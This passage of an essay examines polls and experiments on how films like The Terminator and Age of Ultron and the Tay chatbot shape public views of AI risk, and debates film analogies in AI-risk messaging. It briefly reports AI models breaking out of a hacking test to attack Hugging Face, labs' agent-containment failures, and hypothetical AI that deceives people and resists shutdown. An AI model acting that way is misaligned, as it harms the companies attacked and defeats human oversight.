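There is better evidence that people picture AI as a machine with a body. A quarter of the answers mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues suggest that this could lead the public to worry about killer robots instead of biased algorithms, but they did not test whether it does. People could also get this picture from factory robots, not only from films.

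Cave and colleagues found that people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard the Uprising idea (39 percent, against 47 percent of the better-off group). This surprised them because British tabloids often illustrate stories about AI with the robot from *The Terminator*. The result fits badly with the idea that exposure alone spreads the fear.

Films figure more prominently in a much larger survey, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which questioned 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Of those who had heard of AI, 40 percent said they had learned about it from films or television shows in the past year. Slightly more cited social media (45 percent) and television reports (42 percent), and far fewer cited using AI products themselves (13 percent).

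Kelley and colleagues also asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. About three in ten people in Australia, Canada, the United States and France gave a worried answer. The figure was 21 percent in Brazil, 14 percent in South Korea, 11 percent in Nigeria and 9 percent in India, where excitement was the most common response. The online panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria over-represented city dwellers, and respondents on Indian panels are known for giving answers they think will please.

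Some respondents thought of films. An Australian wrote that AI might be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)", and an American asked whether nobody watched films, because "It ALWAYS ends badly". But the coding scheme put answers that only named *The Terminator* or Skynet in the "futuristic" group, so the figures for worry don't show how often worried respondents mentioned films.

The national pattern fits the theory that popular stories in English-speaking countries emphasize the threat, but it would also fit many others, because the countries compared differ in wealth, job markets and how people already use AI. South Koreans, for example, often mentioned AI assistants and home automation. Kelley and colleagues leave it to others to measure how national stories relate to national feelings. They also cite an analysis of *The New York Times* that found its coverage of AI consistently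 more optimistic than pessimistic, so Americans had at least one optimistic source.

### Attitudes in 2026

Both surveys are dated, because their respondents had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Americans have since become warier. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll from September. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64 percent of adults in that poll said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same share, 63 percent, in February.

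Quinnipiac's polls show that Americans became more pessimistic about AI between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points to 55 percent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were also using AI more, so they were not simply avoiding something unfamiliar.

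These polls cannot show that films about losing control of AI made people want human control, though the wish sounds like a reaction to them. One problem is that most people have seen such films. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 percent had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Many of those 19 percent would have picked up the plots anyway, so there is almost nobody unfamiliar with the stories to compare with the viewers.

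Old films such as *The Terminator* (1984) also can't by themselves explain a 14-point rise in fears about jobs within a year. They might still have prepared people to react badly to the news, but that claim is weaker and harder to test.

Comparing keen viewers with everyone else is also difficult, because people choose what they watch. If anxious people prefer films about killer robots, a poll will find more fear among viewers even if the films change nobody's mind. The poll could find less fear if the films mostly attract people who like robots. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a small 2011 study, found that people who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots, even when the robots in the films were bad. Its researchers recruited participants by word of mouth, on Facebook and at a film exhibition, which would attract robot enthusiasts.

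News coverage has the same problem as films. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, a 2025 study of American opinion, found that the public's strongest concern about AI science was unintended consequences. This matches the media's growing focus on AI's dangers, but the study does not show whether one caused the other.

### Killer robots and science-fiction fans

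To get closer to causes, researchers have to choose what each participant sees. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, partly did this in a 2018 study of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to frighten the public.

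Young and Carpenter describe the experiment on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they had just been reminded of the films, and the other half answered it afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

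Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found the same about the label in an earlier survey and concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are scary. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill.

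People who had seen a lot of science fiction, by contrast, opposed the weapons more than others did, and more strongly still if the researchers had first reminded them of the films. The researchers call this effect strong, though their account for Good Authority gives no figures. The difference between fans and other people could be self-selection, since people choose how much science fiction they watch. The difference between fans who got the reminder and those who didn't is better evidence of cause, because the researchers assigned the reminder at random, but it applies only to a small group.

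The experiment found no effect on everyone else, but it could also have missed a small one. If opinion was evenly split and people could answer only yes or no, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to six points between two groups of 500, so the experiment would probably have missed a real effect of four or five points. A reminder is also much weaker than a film. The study suggests that mentioning killer robots to ordinary people doesn't immediately change their minds, but it doesn't show that decades of films about them have had no influence.

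ICDS (2018), from an Estonian defence think tank, quotes Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, wondering whether anyone would fear these machines if James Cameron had never made *The Terminator*. Experiments on people who already know the story can't answer this bigger question.

Fiction can change political attitudes in a laboratory. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) tested the effect of dystopian stories in three experiments, though none of the stories were about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but contrary to conventional wisdom, they did not reduce trust in politics. A film's plot may well be a poor guide to its effect on the audience. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a 2026 review of research up to 2025, likewise concludes that the effect on laypeople is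 complex and depends heavily on context.

This gives little support to the complaint that people fear the wrong thing. The robot they picture may well come from films, but job losses rank at or near the top of the fears they report. In the eight-country survey, 53 percent expected AI to destroy jobs on balance and 52 percent expected it to leave them with less privacy, neither of which is the threat in *Age of Ultron*.

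Calling a fear wrong also requires a standard, and expert opinion is an imperfect one. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, including AI coming to see humans as a threat. Overall, the experts considered the developments more likely but less risky than the public did. Films might explain some of that gap, but it might also arise because people who choose to work on AI tend to like it.

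### Believing in the danger without giving it priority

A substantial minority of people tell pollsters that AI might kill everyone, which few would do if films had persuaded most people that dangerous AI is only fantasy. Six days before Microsoft launched Tay, Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported that 36 percent of the British public thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. Most people then had no experience of an AI that could hold a conversation.

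*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered U.S. voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction (a quarter of all voters) left AI off that list.

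Barrat might see this as another form of his point, with people treating extinction as they would in a cinema, as something awful that needs no action. But there are more ordinary explanations. Someone worried about rent and healthcare may have no room for AI on a list of two issues, and a danger can seem likely but distant. Some people also agree with alarming statements in polls without having thought about them much.

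In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) propose psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, are bad at imagining exponential growth, and can't connect stories of extinction with their own lives. All of these barriers could arise without films. In a message test with 1,063 respondents, they found support for the view that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to relationships and mental health, raise concern more. The researchers work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, so they have a professional interest in which messages work.

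None of these studies directly tested Barrat's claim by checking whether people find the danger less believable after somebody mentions a film. The polls are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, in which nearly everyone laughs the danger off, but they don't show how many of the remaining sceptics would have been more worried if there had been no Ultron.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

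The complaint about distraction is the best tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five, with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

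If the distraction theory is right, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with reading no headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000 people, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 people, US) |
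|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not used | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not used | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1 to 10 | not used | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter | 1 to 10 | not used | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

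As expected, the extinction headlines raised fears of extinction, by about a quarter of a point. In the third study, which used a ten-point version of the same question, the rise was 0.31 and no longer significant after the correction. The evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms is a single result, a fall of 0.42 in how much people thought those harms would matter, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third study found a small rise instead, and its published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42.

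The other results in the table point the other way or show no effect. In the first study, reading about extinction made people slightly more convinced that AI could do immediate harm. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that this is typical and that concern about one danger from AI rarely reduces concern about another. It also notes that Hoes announced the result with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was probably against the finding.

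In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. Hoes told the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of discussing present ones.

The word "automatically" is a sensible qualification, because the experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. The volunteers came from a paid research panel that was balanced by sex and political leaning but not otherwise representative. More importantly, the critics at *Nature* were also worried about how institutions spend their effort. Talk of extinction could take up an editor's one front page and a parliamentary committee's limited hearings even if every voter stayed just as worried about jobs, and a survey experiment would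 not detect this.

The experiments also used serious news, not films. Headlines about extinction are meant to be believed, whereas a comparison with Ultron reminds people of a film with jokes and a villain whom the heroes defeat. The comparison might distract people more than a headline does, or make less of an impression overall.

### Tay as victim and as threat

Unlike Ultron, Tay left researchers a record of how people reacted to a real system in the days after it failed. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's actions and personality, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, then compared their interpretations to find blind spots.

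Some Twitter users saw Tay as a victim. They called the bot naive and said that it had held up a mirror to society, or that Twitter was a bad village in which to raise a child. Some blamed millennials. Others compared Tay to Donald Trump, then running for president, and treated both as reflections of the country. Neff and Nagy point out that these users assumed technology is neutral until people corrupt it.

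Another group of users saw Tay as a threat. They wrote that the future shown in the *Terminator* films now looked inevitable, or that AI would exploit human weaknesses. One tweet reads "Microsoft created the new Ultron!" Neff and Nagy interpret these reactions as expressing a belief that technology is out of control and leaves people little room to act.

They find neither account of the blame satisfying. People who saw Tay as a victim blamed bad users or humanity in general, while those who saw it as a threat blamed runaway technology. Both accounts make it easy to overlook Microsoft's decisions, such as putting the bot on a platform notorious for harassment. Some critics did stress the company's responsibility at the time. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom Tay had insulted, wrote that designers who do not ask how their product could hurt someone have failed.

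Neff and Nagy describe Tay and its users as acting together, which they call *symbiotic agency*. The term fits the conversations well, since Tay needed people to prompt it and people treated it as a character. It is less useful for deciding who should have prevented the harm, because only Microsoft had built Tay and could switch it off.

The threat tweets also fit their interpretation less well than the victim tweets do. The user who mentioned Ultron named Microsoft as its creator. Another joked about reckless management, imagining an executive at Cyberdyne, the company that builds Skynet, who proposes connecting it to the internet and asks what's the worst that could happen. A film comparison can therefore place blame on the maker, as *Age of Ultron* does with Tony Stark, whereas sympathetically portraying the AI as a corrupted innocent tends to excuse the maker.

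This evidence is suggestive at best. Neff and Nagy give no count for either theme, because their method is meant to describe how people experience something, not to measure how common each reaction is. People who tweet about a chatbot under its own hashtag are unlikely to be typical of the public. Like most of these people, Neff and Nagy assumed that Tay had learned from its users. The tweets show how people explained the incident, but not whether it changed what they thought about AI.

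A later experiment suggests that one encounter with a chatbot may not change how people feel about AI in general. In April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues had some of their 220 participants hold a short conversation with one (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*). General feelings about AI stayed the same. The study was small, though, and reading that a chatbot has praised Hitler might have a stronger effect than an ordinary conversation.

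### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have tested Ultron or Tay as ways of framing AI risk. Existing experiments used headlines, labels, reminders of films in general, and stories about other subjects, so any claim about how these two examples affect audiences is an extrapolation.

Researchers could test the effect of these comparisons with a simple experiment. They could give everyone the same short explanation of why an AI system might pursue the wrong goal, then add a paragraph about Ultron for one group, a paragraph about Tay for another and nothing for the rest. They could then ask participants how believable they find the danger, what they imagine going wrong, whom they would hold responsible and how much they worry about present harms from AI. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasts.

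Such a study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups on an evenly split question. With three groups, it would need roughly 4,700 people, about as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study.

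## Whether people who warn about AI should use film comparisons

People who warn about AI disagree about whether to mention films. Nobody has tested the Ultron comparison on an audience, so they argue mostly from experience, and mostly about *The Terminator*. Much of the debate goes back to a 2021 podcast on which the host, the journalist Matthew Yglesias, asked Kelsey Piper whether that film's story of an AI threatening humanity was "for real". Piper said that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and preferred a comparison with the cigarette company Philip Morris. skluug thought the more honest answer would have been "Yes. That is for real."

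### The case against

The usual argument against the comparison runs as follows:

1. Many people find the plot of *The Terminator* silly.
2. A warning that reminds them of the film will seem silly too.
3. The warning needs support from engineers and officials, who avoid silly causes.
4. So people who give the warning should not invite the comparison.

A commenter, Mauricio, argued against film comparisons in a reply to skluug. Mauricio's reasoning was that most people who hear a warning are busy and quickly decide whether to think about it further. Many machine-learning engineers and technology officials were already sceptical, and their jobs attract practical people. Mauricio also feared that listeners would suspect that the speaker had got the whole idea from a film.

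Another commenter, Gavin, objected that the films put the danger in androids and show people beating them in a fight. A viewer might conclude that we are safe as long as nobody builds armed robots, or that there will be time to fight back. *Age of Ultron* has the same fault.

A third objection was that "AI risk" also covers biased algorithms and mass surveillance, which are nothing like *The Terminator*. skluug accepted this and said the comparison was meant only for the risk that a misaligned AI wipes out humanity.

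### The case for

skluug starts from two premises: people may one day build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. These premises make the film's plot work, and they are also why researchers worry. A speaker who denies the likeness and then describes a machine that exterminates humanity will leave the audience confused, or suspecting a trick. The denial also makes people feel stupid for having had a reasonable thought.

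skluug at first called such denials "fundamentally dishonest", though the result of motivated reasoning and not of deliberate deceit. After Mauricio's reply, skluug withdrew the charge as too idealistic. That was right, because the danger is like the film in some ways and unlike it in others, and a speaker who stresses a real difference isn't lying. But a flat "no" can still mislead a listener who takes it to mean that nobody is worried about extinction.

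Wanting to sound different from a film can also distort the message. Dylan Matthews argued in a Vox article that an AI disaster would be creepier than *The Terminator*, drawing on Paul Christiano's two scenarios of AI failure. Matthews thought the "influence" that AI systems might seek meant influence over people's opinions. Christiano replied that he had meant power in general, with control of the military as a central example. He didn't know whether the misreading had led to the article's angle or the angle had led to the misreading. Either way, the article made his second scenario seem milder than he intended.

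skluug's best argument is that the denial doesn't work. Speakers can drop the time travel and Arnold Schwarzenegger's one-liners without losing anything, but they can't drop the machine that kills everyone, because that is the claim they are making. If it sounds crazy, skluug advises, they should admit that with good humour and carry on.

Yglesias took skluug's side in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* in April 2022, provided that speakers say which part of the story they mean. The useful part is about Skynet, the defence network that starts a nuclear war, and it happens almost entirely off screen. Someone who saw the film 20 years ago remembers an android with a shotgun, and will think the speaker an idiot unless the speaker explains the comparison. Yglesias wrote sample small talk to show how. A safety researcher, asked whether the job is about the Terminator, says "Basically!",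 rules out the androids, explains Skynet in one sentence and agrees that it all sounds weird.

Yglesias also thinks the Terminator films get the politics right. In the second, Sarah Connor tries to prevent Skynet by destroying the research behind it. In the third, it turns out that she only delayed it, which he finds realistic because armed forces compete and none will stop alone. Ultron doesn't illustrate this competition, since Tony Stark has no rivals.

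He also argues that because AI researchers who aren't worried complain about *The Terminator*, those who are worried should embrace it. This argument is weak because the complaint could be correct. A film can be very good at frightening people and still give them the wrong idea, and a campaigner who cares only about frightening them will eventually have to defend that idea.

### Who is listening, and who brings it up

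skluug and Mauricio are partly talking about different situations. skluug's argument about honesty began with a question from an interviewer who had already mentioned the film. Mauricio was thinking of a speaker who has a few minutes with an official and can choose how to begin.

In the second situation, Mauricio has the better argument. An official who hasn't thought of *The Terminator* won't be misled if nobody mentions it, and the speaker can use the time to explain the actual concern. But if a listener asks about the film, a speaker who refuses to discuss it looks evasive. Yglesias's "basically", followed immediately by an explanation of the differences, is then a better answer than yes or no.

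Aryeh Englander, who has often explained AI risk to people, reported that thinking of *The Terminator* didn't usually make the danger seem less plausible to them. They easily separated the time travel from the main idea, and the film made an abstract worry feel real. Englander had often repeated the complaint that Skynet was nothing like the real concern, but finally watched *Terminator 2* and found that the complaint was wrong. These are only one person's impressions. They fit the experiment in which reminding Americans of killer-robot films had no significant effect on most of them, but that experiment didn't examine engineers or officials separately.

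skluug's case is stronger when the audience is the general public. If making AI safe requires a lot of government money, voters will have to understand why. Nobody can explain instrumental convergence to everyone in casual conversation, and any explanation short enough will sound like science fiction. skluug would accept some polite disbelief in return for a few listeners who are shaken. But skluug also admitted that public concern about climate change followed agreement among scientists, and experts on AI had not reached any such agreement.

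### The asteroid films

Supporters of film comparisons can point to one apparent success, the search for dangerous asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, has described how it won political support. A comet's collision with Jupiter made the news in 1994, and two 1998 films about impacts on Earth, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, made a big impression on the public. The search gained support in Washington at about the same time. That support stayed bipartisan, and the search has since done much of what it set out to do.

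Ord doubted that other risks could repeat this, and there are good reasons to agree. The films came after a real collision that astronomers had watched through telescopes, so it is hard to tell how much of the support was due to the films. Searching for asteroids is also cheap and harms nobody's business, while slowing AI would cost a great deal. Share prices slipped in September 2026 when company heads only proposed it. Finally, everyone could see what the money for asteroids would buy, but people who fear AI disagree about the remedy.

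The history of AI films is evidence against the idea. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and skluug asks how one of the most famous threats in fiction could still be among the most neglected in reality. skluug answers that advocates have persuaded themselves that the real threat is different from the fictional one. A simpler explanation is that a film doesn't lead to policy unless people can connect it to something real.

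For AI, the closest parallel to the comet may be the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The alarm that September grew out of that incident and warnings from people inside the companies. No new film was involved, and Ultron didn't return to the screen until October.

### How politicians and company heads use the same stories

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. His warning, quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), was about software. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be "capable of taking over the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage.

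President Trump answered two days later with six posts. In one, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he called it a hoax that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump named no film, but he was rejecting the film version of the danger. That version is much easier to reject than Amodei's forecast, which was based on a real attack and didn't depend on marching robots.

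Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on, uses the label more openly. In January he complained on a podcast about an "end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative" (quoted in Tom's Guide's *'People have painted a doomer narrative'*). In July he urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that had not materialised, and said of the imagined future, "it's science fiction" (Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). According to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he called the end of humanity "complete nonsense".

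Huang also argues that some companies may be talking about safety because they hope for regulations that favour them. This argument is better than the label, and it deserves an answer whatever anyone thinks of films. The same suspicion applies to Huang, since slower AI development would mean fewer orders for chips.

Vice President JD Vance used an older story to challenge AI developers. On the *All-In* podcast he asked why the people building the most advanced AI were saying "we've built Frankenstein" and proposing a world government for AI as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said (quoted in Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026)). He didn't call the danger a hoax, and he said that by all accounts Amodei sincerely believed in it. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that he wanted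 Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China.

"Stop" is good advice for Victor Frankenstein, who works alone, but AI companies have competitors, which is why some of their managers ask governments to make everyone slow down together. Vance also complained that companies could not get the tools to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models. That concern is reasonable, but it is mainly about people misusing an obedient system, and talk of a monster obscures it.

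Lawmakers who wanted guardrails could also use *Frankenstein*. *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026) reported on their efforts to pass some before the November elections. The story doesn't favour either policy, because if the maker says the monster is loose, one listener could conclude that we should regulate him and another that we should tell him to fix the problem himself.

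Elon Musk has used *The Terminator* both to warn about AI and to recommend himself. In April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, he told a jury that AI "could kill us all", and gave *The Terminator* as the bad outcome and *Star Trek* as the good one (Roytburg, 2026). He also testified that if his side built the robots, he could make sure they were safe and "we don't have a Terminator future situation" (TechRadar's *‘The worst-case situation is where it is a Terminator situation’*). A warning about dangerous robots can easily become an argument for buying robots from a different company.

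Sceptics can use comparisons to fiction without dismissing every harm. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build a superintelligence but still thinks the attempt is dangerous.

Avoiding films therefore gives speakers less protection than Mauricio hoped. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, warned in literal terms of systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His post had more than 150 million views within two days, so a warning doesn't need a film to spread. Even so, the president was talking about robots less than a week later. Literal wording does let the public compare the warning with the reply, whereas Trump's answer would have been fair if Amodei had written about the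 Terminator.

Literal warnings can fail in other ways. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for *Fortune*, complained that Coxon's post left people anxious without telling them what to do about it.

### Other comparisons

Speakers who want an example but not a killer robot have several to choose from.

| Comparison | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Frankenstein | Makers are responsible for what they make | Competitors who would carry on if one maker stopped |
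| The sorcerer's apprentice | A machine can do harm without malice, by carrying out an order | Deception, and the difficulty of giving an AI any chosen goal |
| A cigarette company | A business can profit from a harmful product | A product that acts on its own |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Real models have got out of a test and attacked a real company | How much worse a future attack might be |

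Nate Soares recommends the sorcerer's apprentice because the broom does harm without rebelling, but he acknowledges a gap in the comparison. He told Nautilus that a more important problem than choosing the right goal is that nobody understands well how to point a very capable system in any particular direction. In the cartoon, magic does this for Mickey. The sorcerer also comes home and stops the flood, whereas nobody more powerful is waiting to rescue people from a superintelligence. An official who dislikes comparisons to *The Terminator* may not find a cartoon about an enchanted broom more persuasive.

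Piper's comparison to a cigarette company is the easiest for officials to take seriously, since they have regulated cigarettes for decades. It suits harms that a company knows about and plays down. skluug objected that an AI that wipes out humanity is far more like Skynet than Philip Morris, and for that danger, skluug is plainly right.

People who warn about AI can avoid the charge of getting their ideas from films by citing real incidents, and by the summer of 2026 there were several. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced, within a few weeks, serious failures to contain AI agents. In August, Congressman Suhas Subramanyam gave the keynote at an event on the subject that LawAI held with a Washington think tank.

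However, speakers need to describe incidents carefully. A speaker who leaves out that the models in the Hugging Face incident were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards gives opponents an easy reply. The incident is strong evidence that models can break out of a test and into another company's computers, but Amodei's fear that a swarm could soon take over the internet is a forecast that also depends on how fast the models improve and how good the defences are.

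### Two sentences rewritten

"AI could become Ultron" sounds like a forecast, but it could mean at least two things. The speaker may expect a superintelligence with the wrong goal, or a language model that slips into a hostile persona while it has tools to act with. Suppose the first is meant. The word "become" then has to go, because it suggests a harmless program that wakes up one evening as a monster. So do the robots and the hatred, since the danger requires neither. The sentence also needs to mention the people who are building the thing. The result might be:

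> Companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people, and they don't yet know how to make sure such a system will pursue the goals they intend. A system with other goals might deceive people and resist shutdown, and it could kill a great many of us, perhaps everyone.

A sceptic can now dispute a specific part of the claim, arguing that the companies may fail to build such a system, that they may learn to control it, or that it may turn out to be much less powerful than people fear. "AI could become Ultron" is easy to laugh at and has no specific parts to dispute. The new version still lacks an estimate of how likely the disaster is. A speaker who has one should add it and say whose it is, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic did when he wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone at ">10% within the next decade".

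"AI could become another Tay" usually means that AI will learn hatred from the internet. Nobody has established that Tay learned it from the people who talked to it, so an accurate sentence has to rest on what Microsoft did:

A company that releases a chatbot to the public without properly testing it against hostile users may find it posting racist abuse within hours, as Microsoft did in 2016.

A speaker who is worried about newer systems need only add, "If the system can also move money or delete files, switching it off may not undo the damage."

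These versions are several times as long as the originals, too long for a headline, and so much harder to remember that few people would repeat them in conversation. Someone asked whether AI could really turn into Ultron might borrow from Yglesias and say, "Partly. Forget the robot army, but researchers do worry about a machine that has the wrong goal and is too powerful to stop."
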